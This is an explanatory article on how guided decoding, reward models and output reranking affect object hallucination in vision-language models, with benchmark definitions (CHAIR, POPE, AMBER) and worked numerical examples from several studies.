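# Guided decoding and output reranking in vision-language models, and what happens when the guidance conflicts with the image

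## How a vision-language model produces text and where it can be steered

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and screenshots, and describe surroundings to blind users. Training fixes most of a model's behaviour, but whoever runs the model can still change its output without retraining. Guided decoding changes the scores the model gives to possible next words as it writes. Output reranking scores several candidate answers from the model and keeps the best.

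Both methods add a signal, usually called guidance, to the model's own scores. Guidance may come from a second model that grades answers, a required format, a safety rule or a document in the prompt. It may conflict with the image, and the answer can then become better formatted or score higher while describing the image less accurately.

### From image to next token

First, a neural network called the vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. A smaller network, the projector, then maps those lists into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting visual tokens go into the model's input alongside the tokens of the user's instruction (a token is the unit, a word or part of one, that the model writes at each step). In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) counted 173,173 visual tokens for 500 photographs, or about 346 per photograph, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B,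 an open model with seven billion parameters.

The model then writes one token at a time. Call the visual tokens $v$, the instruction $x$ and the text written so far $y_{<t}$. At step $t$ the model computes a raw score, the logit $z_w$, for every token $w$ in its vocabulary (151,665 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid v, x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}$$

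A decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats until the model produces an end marker. This is called autoregressive generation, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A wrong word becomes part of the input for every later word.

In their survey of decoding methods, *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort the classical rules into deterministic and random ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it can miss a more probable text. Suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "broccoli" 0.4, and the best next word has a probability of 0.3 after "a" and 0.8 after "broccoli". Greedy decoding takes "a" and produces a two-word text with probability 0.18, while starting with "broccoli" would have given 0.32. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most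 probable partial texts at each step and would find the better text here, though it does not guarantee the most probable text overall.

Sampling picks the next token at random, weighted by probability. The logits are divided by a temperature before the softmax. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and high temperatures spread it more evenly. Top-k sampling picks only from the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

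These rules use only the model's own probabilities, but the choice between them affects how accurate the text is, and more probable text is not always more accurate. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied an earlier generation of captioning systems and found that a beam of five generally produced fewer invented objects than a beam of one. But in one system, trained to maximise a standard caption-quality score, 12.2% of captions contained an invented object with a beam of five, compared with 10.8% with a beam of one.

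### How the language prior can outweigh the picture

A visual hallucination is text that states something the image does not support. An often suspected cause is the language prior, the model's tendency to write what is common in text regardless of what the image shows. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) traces this tendency to statistical patterns that the language model memorised in pretraining, before it was connected to a vision encoder.

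In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a captioning system wrote that a plate of food held broccoli "and a fork", although the photograph showed no fork. The researchers had trained two auxiliary models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and it listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone, and its first choice was "fork". Across the captioning systems they tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make mistakes like the second model's.

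The prior can outweigh the picture because both contribute to a single number, the word's logit. Suppose the words so far favour "fork" over "carrot" by 3 logits, and a blurred picture favours "carrot" by 1. Even if the model counts the picture double, "fork" stays ahead by 1 logit, which softmax turns into odds of about 2.7 to 1. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, make a similar argument about prompts whose text contradicts the image. They fitted a two-parameter rule that separates the strength of each piece of evidence from the model's bias towards text or image. The rule predicted whether a model would follow the text or the image under combinations of image and text degradation that it had not been fitted to. It also explains how a model can follow the text while giving visual evidence more weight.

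Cho and Kim had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 photographs by greedy decoding and recorded, at each step, the highest score among objects in the picture and the highest among absent ones. Over all steps, these averaged 24.49 for present objects and 20.24 for absent ones. When they removed the visual tokens and fed the model the same captions, absent objects led 22.66 to 21.83, so the image clearly helps the model favor present objects. But at the 190 steps where the model had named an absent object, absent objects led both with the image (36.44 to 32.00) and without it (35.23 to 30.26).

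At 63.2% of those 190 steps, the 50 most probable tokens included a word for an object in the picture. At 95.8% of them, the top 500 did, which is 0.33% of the vocabulary. This suggests that adjusting scores could recover a correct word, but the test is generous because it counts a synonym for any object in the picture as a hit, whether or not the word would have fitted the sentence.

Other evidence also suggests that errors arise more in the final decision than in perception. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) covers five models and includes only cases where the model had first answered a series of probing questions about the visual evidence correctly. Accuracy on the final task was still lower where the language prior was very strong. The researchers then reworded captions (100 pairs per model) to weaken the prior without changing the visual content, and this could change the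 final decision. This is better evidence than the correlation between prior strength and accuracy, because the image and the answers to the probes stayed the same.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that some visual tokens also carry cues to the habitual answer, so the habit does not come only from the text. Blocking those tokens raised accuracy on all five tasks for both models tested, and raised it more than blocking the same number of random tokens. A correct answer also does not prove that the model used the image. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), which tests estimates of objects' real size from a single picture, large vision-language models beat a text-only run of ChatGPT 5.5 on only one of two sets of images.

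### Three points of intervention

Wang and colleagues distinguish decoding from rewriting the prompt and from altering the model's internal activations. Guidance can enter decoding at three points, each requiring a different kind of access to the model.

The earliest place to steer the output is the score of the next token. Before the decoding rule picks a token, software can raise some logits, lower others or exclude tokens entirely. Contrastive decoding works here, running the model a second time on a weakened input and boosting the tokens that score higher in the normal run. A rule can also allow only tokens that keep the output in a valid format. The operator must be able to read and overwrite the logits at every step.

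Guidance can also choose among partial answers. The model writes several versions of the next sentence, a scorer rates them, and the model continues from the highest-rated one. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) describes such a search with two reward models (models that score an answer's quality), one to discourage mentions of objects absent from the image and one to encourage coverage of those present. The search doesn't require access to logits, but it does need an outside scorer and an interface that lets the model repeatedly resume from a given half-written text.

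The last point where the output can be steered is the complete answer. In best-of-N, the model writes N whole answers and a scorer keeps one. This requires only repeated sampling and a scorer, so it is the easiest method to run on somebody else's model. However, the scorer can only choose from what the model wrote. If each of eight answers independently mentioned the missing fork with probability 0.7, all eight would mention it about 6% of the time. In practice the answers are unlikely to be independent, because the model generates them all from the same prior and the same visual tokens, and the true figure would then be higher.

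Current commercial interfaces allow only part of this. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom temperature and top-p values or log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). The November entry for GPT-6.2 lists no change to this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers must remove these settings unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is set to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so developers can use these settings on those three models by turning off reasoning.

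Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Google has been more permissive, at least with its older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The documentation of LangChain4j, a programming library, shows temperature, top-p, top-k and log probabilities among that model's settings.

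Log probabilities, where available, let a developer inspect the scores, but guidance at the token level has to change them. OpenAI still offers Structured Outputs, which enforces a format the developer specifies. The only other option is best-of-N, in which the developer sends the same request several times and scores the answers with a separate model. Without a temperature setting, the developer cannot control how much the answers differ. These limits largely explain why most experiments on guidance use open models of roughly 2 to 40 billion parameters, which researchers can run on their own machines. Results on those models may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

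### Faithful to the image, faithful to the instruction

An answer is faithful to the image if the picture supports what it states, and faithful to the instruction if it does what the user asked. Suppose a user asks for a description, in exactly one sentence, of a photograph of a dog asleep on a red sofa. "A dog sleeps on a red sofa beside a cat" meets the length requirement but mentions a cat that isn't in the picture, while "A dog is asleep. The sofa is red." is accurate but uses two sentences. Guidance may improve one kind of faithfulness while reducing the other, so a rise in an overall quality score does not show which one improved.

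### How researchers count errors

The measures that recur most often in this literature concern the image alone. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, comes from Rohrbach and colleagues. It checks captions against 80 kinds of everyday object that annotators have marked in COCO, a large public collection of photographs. A program extracts the nouns from the caption and maps synonyms to the 80 categories, so that "player" counts as "person". It then compares them with the annotators' labels and with captions that people wrote for the same image. Both sources are necessary. The labels include only "dining table" where people say "table" of many things, and people leave out objects that the labels include. CHAIR yields two rates:

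$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

If a model produces the caption "A woman and a dog sit on a bench with a laptop and an umbrella" for a photograph with no umbrella, one of the five objects it names is absent, so the caption's instance rate, $\text{CHAIR}_i$, is 1/5 or 20%. The caption rate, $\text{CHAIR}_s$, counts the whole caption as hallucinated, whether one object is absent or all five are. Longer captions give a model more chances to name an absent object. Rohrbach and colleagues found an invented object in 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions on their main test, all of them short. Cho and Kim asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe photographs in detail, and 176 of its 500 captions, or 35%, contained an invented object, at an average length of 177 tokens.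 Because the captions differ so much in length, these figures don't show that the newer model is worse.

A caption can also avoid errors by leaving objects out. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports CHAIR alongside object recall, which is the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. If the photograph above contains eight annotated objects, the original caption, which correctly names four, has a recall of 50%. Shortening it to "A woman sits on a bench" lowers the instance rate from 20% to zero but also lowers recall to 25%. Which caption is better depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people disagreed about whether correctness or coverage mattered more to them.

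*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of free text. Its three versions differ in how they choose the absent objects to ask about. The random version draws them from the whole dataset, and the popular version uses the most frequent objects missing from the image. The adversarial version tests the model's reliance on association by using missing objects that usually appear with those in the image, such as skis for a scene with a snowboard. Each version has 3,000 questions, half with the answer yes. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger set that applies all three versions to 500 images from each of three datasets. With six questions per image in each version,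 the set has 27,000 questions.

POPE reports accuracy, precision (how many of the model's yes answers are right), recall (how many of the objects really present get a yes), F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the share of yes answers. The share of yes answers helps reveal a bias toward yes, which recall and F1 can hide. A model that always answers yes has a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67%, but an accuracy of only 50%. The evaluator must also decide how to extract the answer, for instance by searching the generated text for "yes" or "no", and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) argues that such choices can distort the comparison.

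Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, joined the two approaches in one benchmark of 1,004 images. They used no language model as judge, only annotations and word matching. One half asks the model to describe the image and computes four figures for each answer, which it then averages:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent
- Cover, the share of annotated objects that the answer mentions, in other words object recall
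- Hal, which is 1 if the answer contains any absent object and 0 if not
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed beforehand as absent but likely to be imagined

The other half consists of yes/no questions about whether objects exist, their attributes (colour, number, action) and whether two objects touch. Precision and recall here treat "no" as the positive class, whereas POPE treats "yes" as positive. LLaVA, an early open model, had a recall of 21.0%, meaning it answered "no" to only about a fifth of the questions for which "no" was correct.

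The results for two 2023 models show why one number is not enough. Of the objects GPT-4V mentioned, 4.6% were absent from the image, against 5.5% for Qwen-VL, but more of GPT-4V's answers contained at least one absent object (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also had higher Cover, the share of annotated objects mentioned (67.1% against 49.4%). The combined AMBER score is the average of 1 − CHAIR and the F1 on the yes/no questions, which gives GPT-4V 91.4 and Qwen-VL 89.7. The score leaves out Cover, so it does not penalise a method that cuts errors by making the model mention fewer objects.

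## Scoring candidate sentences against the image

CHAIR and AMBER rely on labels that a new photograph doesn't have, so a program choosing between candidate sentences needs another way to estimate which one fits the image. An early method used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Later methods train reward models to score the sentences and let the user decide how much accuracy to trade for detail.

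### CLIP-guided decoding

CLIP has two neural networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training on captioned images brings the two lists close together when the text matches the image, and the cosine of the angle between them is their similarity score. LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in many of these experiments, takes its vision encoder from CLIP.

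Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, first tested whether this score can detect sentences that mention absent objects. They had three open models describe 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from NoCaps, which includes many kinds of object that COCO lacks. The models were InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5, all built on language models with seven billion parameters. They compared CLIP similarity with the model's own confidence, measured as the average log probability of a sentence's tokens. Confidence separated accurate sentences from inaccurate ones only weakly, and it got worse towards the end of a caption. CLIP similarity generally did better, especially in later sentences.

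Checking also matters most for later sentences, because all three models invented more objects as their captions went on. Early errors causing later ones cannot fully explain this pattern, since it remained when the researchers counted only the first faulty sentence in each caption. The models also assigned higher probabilities to their sentences about COCO images than to those about unfamiliar NoCaps images. Developers often use COCO for training, so high confidence may partly reflect familiarity.

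The resulting method, CLIP-guided decoding, works like beam search but with whole sentences. The program holds *N* partial captions, samples *M* possible next sentences for each, and keeps the *N* best of the extended captions. With the default of three and three, nine candidates compete for three places at every step. The score of a partial caption $c$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_t$ is

$$F(c) = (1-\alpha)\, f_\theta(c) + \alpha\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \text{sim}(v, s_i)$$

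where $f_\theta(c)$ is the average log probability per token, $\text{sim}(v, s_i)$ is the CLIP similarity between the image and a sentence, and $\alpha$ is the guidance strength.

The default $\alpha$ of 0.99 is less extreme than it looks, because log probabilities vary much more than CLIP similarities. Suppose one caption leads by 0.5 in average log probability and another by 0.02 in similarity. After weighting, the first lead becomes 0.005 and the second about 0.020, so the second caption wins. The first would win if its lead in log probability were more than about 2, which gives some protection against odd sentences that happen to get high CLIP similarities.

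On 500 COCO images, CLIP-guided decoding cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 44.7% to 29.7%. The share of all mentioned objects that were absent fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. With the CLIP weight $\alpha$ set to zero, the results were close to greedy decoding, so most of the gain came from CLIP, not from having more candidates. The captions covered slightly fewer of the objects present (79.0%, down from 81.3%) and were about three words shorter on average.

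Deng and colleagues obtained these results with SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP. When they replaced it with the CLIP model that supplies LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, the rate of absent objects still fell to 8.8%. The encoder therefore already contained much of the information needed to reject the errors, which fits the earlier evidence that many errors arise after perception. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning weakened the original link between image and text.

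But CLIP has weaknesses too. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open questions about images, guidance improved LLaVA-1.5 at most skills but made it worse at spatial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor handling of relations between objects. If CLIP gives "a dog under a table" and "a table under a dog" nearly the same score, it can't help the model choose between them.

### Separate rewards for accuracy and coverage

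A single similarity score also doesn't let the user choose between a cautious description and a thorough one. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas et al.) introduces multimodal reward-guided decoding, which uses one reward for accuracy and another for coverage and lets the user set their relative weight.

The hallucination reward, $r_{\text{hal}}$, comes from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, to which the researchers added a layer that outputs a single number. They trained it on preference pairs. Each pair contains an image, an instruction and two responses, of which the preferred one avoids hallucinations that the other contains. Four public datasets supplied about 40,000 pairs, with a fifth of each held out for validation. If the preferred response receives the score $r^+$ and the other $r^-$, training minimises

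$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + (r^+ - 1)^2 + (r^-)^2$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The first term shrinks as the preferred response moves ahead, while the other two pull the scores towards 1 and 0, so that the reward has roughly the same range as the second reward. Scores of 0.8 for the good response and 0.3 for the bad one give a loss of about 0.60. With the scores swapped, the loss is about 2.10.

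The finished reward model ranked the preferred response higher in 82.1% of held-out pairs, but in only 67.7% of 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback, which it had not trained on. Guessing would give 50%. Neither figure measures how much the model relied on the image and how much on the wording. Adding 83,000 training pairs from another dataset raised the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image from 5.3% to 7.8% in captions chosen with equal weight on both rewards.

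The coverage reward, $r_{\text{rec}}$, needs no training because it combines existing tools. An object detector, OWLv2, lists the things it finds in the image. A language tool extracts the nouns from the caption, and a further model converts both lists into vectors so that the program can compare their meanings. A noun counts as a match if its similarity to at least one detected object exceeds 0.5. The reward divides the number of matching nouns by the number of detected objects:

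$$r_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\text{nouns in the caption that match a detected object}}{\text{objects detected in the image}}$$

The user sets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the total score is

$$s = w \cdot r_{\text{hal}} + (1-w) \cdot r_{\text{rec}}$$

At each step, the method samples *k* sentences, appends each one to the text so far, scores the results and continues from the best one. Unlike CLIP-guided decoding, it keeps only one partial caption and uses the model's own probabilities only to sample sentences.

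Suppose the detector is given the photograph of a woman and a dog on a bench with a laptop, and it lists all four plus an umbrella that isn't there. The caption so far is "A woman sits on a bench." One candidate continues "A dog sits beside her", and another continues "A dog sits beside her, next to a laptop and an umbrella." With the shorter candidate, the caption mentions three of the five listed objects, so the coverage reward is 0.6. With the longer one, it mentions all five, so the reward is 1.0. Assume the hallucination rewards are 0.9 for the shorter candidate and 0.3 for the longer one.

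| Candidate | $r_{\text{hal}}$ | $r_{\text{rec}}$ | Score at $w = 0.75$ | Score at $w = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.825** | 0.675 |
| Dog, laptop and umbrella | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.475 | **0.825** |

The program keeps the accurate sentence at $w = 0.75$ and the one with the umbrella at $w = 0.25$. The choice flips at $w = 0.4$. A reader would probably want a sentence that mentions only the dog and the laptop, but the program can't return one because the model did not sample one.

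### What changing the weight does

Mañas and colleagues tested the method on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 with thirty candidates per sentence, using 5,000 images from COCO and about 1,000 from AMBER. The table shows CHAIR's instance rate and object recall for COCO, and Hal and Cover for AMBER.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | COCO: absent objects | COCO: recall | AMBER: captions with an error | AMBER: coverage |
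|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.05% | 81.30% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| $w = 1$ | 4.53% | 76.04% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| $w = 0.75$ | 4.76% | 76.84% | 17.3% | 56.7% |
| $w = 0.5$ | 5.34% | 78.63% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
| $w = 0.25$ | 7.67% | 81.56% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
| $w = 0$ | 24.20% | 85.23% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

With all the weight on the hallucination reward, the rate of absent objects on COCO fell by 10.5 percentage points (about 70% in relative terms), and recall fell by 5.3 points (6.5%). The captions were slightly longer than the greedy ones, so shorter captions do not explain the drop in absent objects.

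Each additional point of recall brings more error as the weight $w$ moves towards coverage. On COCO, lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.5 adds 2.6 points of recall and 0.8 points of error, while lowering it from 0.25 to 0 adds 3.7 points of recall and 16.5 points of error. The trade-off is less severe than the endpoints suggest, because at $w = 0.25$ the guided captions roughly match greedy decoding on recall with about half its rate of absent objects. These captions are 17% longer and take more computation to produce.

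The right weight depends on the images, though. On AMBER, $w = 1$ already reduces errors and improves coverage, while $w = 0.25$ makes errors more common than under greedy decoding. Mañas and colleagues attribute this to the number of objects detected. In a sample of 500 images, the detector found an average of 21.4 objects per COCO image and 9.9 per AMBER image. Since the coverage reward divides by that number, it tends to be smaller on COCO and needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Anyone who uses the method on other images would have to tune $w$ again, preferably on labeled examples.

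The researchers also tried SigLIP in place of their trained hallucination reward. At $w = 1$, the rate of absent objects on COCO was 7.19% and recall was 73.71%, both worse than with the trained reward. The search and the number of candidates were the same, so the difference comes from the scorer. SigLIP accepts only short texts, so it scored only the latest sentence, while the trained PaliGemma reward scored the whole caption so far. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of training from the effect of the longer context.

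Newer models gained less. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 11 billion parameters, had already gone through preference training that included examples about accuracy to the image. Under greedy decoding, only 5.82% of the objects it mentioned on COCO were absent from the image. Guidance at $w = 1$ lowered this by about a quarter, to 4.38%, while recall fell from 71.45% to 69.54%. SmolVLM-2, with 2.2 billion parameters, went from 6.06% to 4.32%, with a similar loss of recall. At $w = 0.5$, Llama kept its original recall and still mentioned fewer absent objects (4.76%). Neither reward model needed retraining for these tests. The 70% reduction seen with LLaVA-1.5 should not be expected from every model.

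### Rewarding objects that are not there

At $w = 0$ the program chooses every sentence for coverage alone. Recall on COCO rises by 3.9 points, as the reward's designers intended, but the rate of absent objects also rises by 9.2 points, to 24.20%. Nearly three quarters of the captions mention something that is not in the picture, compared with about half under greedy decoding. The caption chosen for a photograph of an otter beside some frisbees added a boat, and the one for a photograph of a hillside by a river added a train car, railway tracks, people and a bridge.

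The formula for $r_{\text{rec}}$ explains part of this. Nouns that match a detected object raise the score, but nouns that match nothing don't lower it. A sentence that lists eight things, four of them present, therefore scores higher than one that lists only three things, all present. Even a perfect detector would not remove this incentive. The formula also counts nouns instead of distinct objects, so "sofa" and "couch" can both raise the score for a single sofa.

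Detection errors add to the problem. On COCO images, OWLv2 had a precision of 63% and a recall of 56%, so over a third of its detections matched no labelled object, and it missed over two fifths of the labelled objects. False detections reward the model for naming absent objects, as with the umbrella above, and missed detections give it no credit for naming real ones. Some of the apparent false detections may be real objects that COCO has no category for, so the true precision could be higher. The tool that extracts nouns from captions had similar error rates, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 55%.

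A better-matched detector can reduce the trade-off. When the researchers switched to the DETR detector at $w = 0.5$, COCO recall rose from 78.63% to 82.04% and the rate of absent objects barely changed (5.37% against 5.34%). This setting beat greedy decoding on both measures. On AMBER, however, coverage fell from 60.8% to 53.5%, and errors fell too. The standard version of DETR learned the same categories that CHAIR counts, which probably explains why it helped on COCO. *See Fair, Speak Truth* (Azeez, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a method that adjusts the model's attention instead of choosing between sentences. Poor object proposals sometimes led the method to amplify content that was not in the image.

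The failure depends on the candidates as well as the scorer. With the same coverage reward and thirty candidates, the rate of absent objects at $w = 0$ rose only from 5.82% to 6.89% on Llama-3.2-Vision and from 6.06% to 7.09% on SmolVLM-2. Those models invent fewer objects to begin with, and the researchers sampled from them at a temperature of 0.2 instead of LLaVA-1.5's 1.0, so the candidates were probably less varied. A flawed reward does more damage when the pool contains more bad sentences that it scores highly. The experiments changed the model and the temperature together, so they cannot show which mattered more.

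### Choosing by sentence or by whole caption

Multimodal reward-guided decoding becomes ordinary best-of-N if it scores only complete captions. Mañas and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaVA-1.5 with the same hallucination reward. Choosing among five candidates after every sentence produced captions that mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image than choosing among thirty complete captions did.

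Sentence-level search has an advantage over best-of-N because it can combine accurate sentences from different attempts, whereas best-of-N needs them all in the same caption. Suppose a caption has five sentences, each with an independent 50% chance of being accurate, and a scorer recognises accuracy perfectly. A complete caption is then fully accurate 1 time in 32, so best-of-N with thirty captions has about a 61% chance of including an accurate one. With only five candidates per sentence, sentence-level search finds an accurate sentence 97% of the time at each step and 85% of the time at all five steps, and it generates 25 sentences instead of 150. It also removes an error before the model writes anything that builds on it.

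Scorers are imperfect, and repeated selection gives them more chances to make mistakes. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) notes that a reward model for individual reasoning steps is useful only if its scores clearly separate right steps from wrong ones. The same condition applies to a model that scores sentences in a caption.

Generating more candidates takes longer, but the time grows more slowly than the number of candidates because a graphics processor can generate many at once. On an NVIDIA A100 data-centre chip, greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds per caption, while guided decoding took 6.79 seconds with ten candidates and 14.78 seconds with thirty. Guided decoding reduced the rate of absent objects from 15.05% to 5.76% with ten candidates and to 4.53% with thirty, so about ten is a sensible limit for most users. Beam search with thirty beams took 15.14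 seconds and had a rate of 15.68%, slightly above greedy decoding. It ran on different software, so the times are not strictly comparable, but the result shows that extra computation does little to reduce errors when the model's own probabilities guide the search.

Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern for CLIP-guided decoding. On a consumer graphics card, greedy decoding took 3.79 seconds per caption. CLIP-guided decoding with one partial caption and three candidates per step took 7.07 seconds and lowered the rate of mentioned objects that weren't in the image from 13.1% to 9.9%. With three partial captions and five candidates for each, it took 29.81 seconds and lowered the rate to 6.8%.

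### Predicting how a sentence will continue

The rewards described so far score only the text already written, but an accurate sentence can lead to errors later. If a caption says "Several other items are visible in the background", the model will probably go on to name some, whether or not the picture shows them clearly. A value model is meant to account for this by estimating the quality of both the current sentence and the text likely to follow.

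Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, built such a model, VisVM, from a copy of LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B, an open vision-language model. They sampled five descriptions for each of 9,215 COCO images and split them into pairs of consecutive sentences. For each pair, training moved the value of the first sentence towards

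$$r_i + \gamma\, V(y_{i+1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the current sentence's CLIP similarity to the image, $V(y_{i+1})$ is the predicted value of the next sentence, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later sentences count less. Because the next sentence's value depends on the sentence after it, the values of earlier sentences gradually come to reflect later errors. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and one sentence has a similarity of 0.30 and usually leads to a sentence with a value of 0.50. Its value is $0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.50 = 0.75$. A second sentence that usually leads to one with a value of 0.60 has a value of $0.28 + 0.9 \times 0.60 = 0.82$, so VisVM would choose it despite its lower CLIP similarity of 0.28.

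In the test on 500 COCO images, VisVM chose among six candidates for each sentence. In the best-of-N baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose among thirty complete captions. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations before committing to a sentence, used CLIP similarity as its reward.

| LLaVA-Next 7B | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned | AMBER coverage |
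|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 32.4% | 5.9% | 63.9% |
| CLIP-guided search | 28.4% | 5.5% | 66.1% |
| Best-of-30, judged by GPT-4o | 27.1% | 5.2% | 65.3% |
| VisVM | 26.2% | 4.6% | 66.8% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 25.9% | 4.7% | 67.3% |

VisVM reduced errors while raising coverage, so it did not simply make the model mention less. Tree search did about as well but needed roughly seven times the computation. The researchers also trained separate value models for two other seven-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-OV and Qwen2-VL, and search guided by these value models again did better than search guided by CLIP. On Qwen2-VL, 24.5% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image with VisVM, compared with 27.3% with CLIP and 30.8% with greedy decoding.

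It is less clear how much of this comes from looking ahead. To isolate that effect, Wang and colleagues had CLIP and VisVM each pick one sentence from the same six candidates, then finished the caption by greedy decoding. The captions mentioned an absent object in 31.6% of cases with CLIP's choice and 30.9% with VisVM's. On 500 images, that is a difference of three or four captions, too few to tell whether looking ahead helped. Repeating the choice at every sentence produces the larger gap in the table, so the benefit may accumulate. But VisVM is also much larger than CLIP and was trained on this kind of description, so it might score the current sentence more accurately too.

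*Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (Deria, Dukre and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViMaR, a system designed to make value-guided search faster. ViMaR first uses a value model to choose the best of thirty complete captions, then searches for new sentences only where the caption seems unsupported by the image or omits something. The paper reports that, on LLaVA-Next, 23.1% of ViMaR's captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, and that each caption took 108 seconds, compared with 462 for VisVM.

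There are two reasons to treat that improvement with caution. The comparison does not report coverage, so it does not show whether ViMaR's captions mention fewer real objects. Its error rates for greedy decoding, best-of-N, CLIP and VisVM are also identical to those of Wang and colleagues, who drew their images from COCO's 2014 validation set, whereas Deria and colleagues describe a random sample from the 2017 set. If Deria and colleagues reused the older figures, the methods were not all tested on the same images.

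The published reward formula also contradicts its description. Deria and colleagues describe a penalty for sentences whose CLIP similarity $\delta$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, but the formula gives these sentences a reward of $\tau - \delta$, which increases as similarity falls. With a threshold of 0.25, a sentence with a similarity of 0.10 would get a reward of 0.15, while one with a similarity of 0.20 would get only 0.05. The intended formula was presumably $\delta - \tau$, and anyone reproducing the work would need to check which version the code uses.

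### The limits of sampling and selection

Even a perfect scorer needs a faithful answer among the samples. If each sample is faithful with probability *p*, and the samples are independent, then *n* of them include at least one faithful answer with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $n = 30$, this is about 0.96, so thirty samples seem almost enough to make up for a model that is usually wrong.

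That figure assumes the same 10% chance for every image. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), Bay and Yearick show that the formula gives only an upper limit when success rates vary, as they do if some images are harder than others. Suppose the model has a 50% chance per sample on one image in five and no chance on the rest. The average is still 10%, but thirty samples contain a faithful answer for only about 20% of images. The other images might show an unusual object that the model always mistakes for a common one. A higher temperature might produce a faithful answer for those images, but it would also produce more varied errors for the scorer to reject.

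Even when the samples include a faithful answer, the scorer must also rank it first. Suppose three of thirty candidates are faithful, and the scorer ranks a faithful candidate above an unfaithful one 82% of the time, about the accuracy of the hallucination reward on its held-out pairs. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the top-scoring candidate is faithful only about 56% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. In the remaining cases, nearly half, an unfaithful candidate scores highest by chance.

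Voting returns the most common answer, so it needs no scorer. It works if errors are scattered, but Bay and Yearick, who studied language models without images, point out that when the most common answer is wrong, extra samples only make it win more reliably. In vision-language models, the language prior is likely to create this situation, for example by making most samples put a fork beside the plate when the image shows none.

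Similar limits may explain why gains on visual reasoning tasks have been modest. *VisConf* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models improved only slightly by voting on their own samples or choosing among them by simple features such as length. A separate reward model can supply better information, but it adds the expense of training or running it. Having the generator judge its own samples avoids the need for a second model, but *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model may overrate its own answers.

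## When the scorer does not use the image

A scorer can rank answers correctly without using the image. In the preference pairs that train a reward model, the worse answer may be shorter than the better one or contain more irrelevant detail. A model that learns these patterns will rank most of the pairs correctly, and training does little to make it use the image for pairs it can already rank from the text. This becomes a problem when the model has to choose between answers in the same style that differ only in what they claim about the image.

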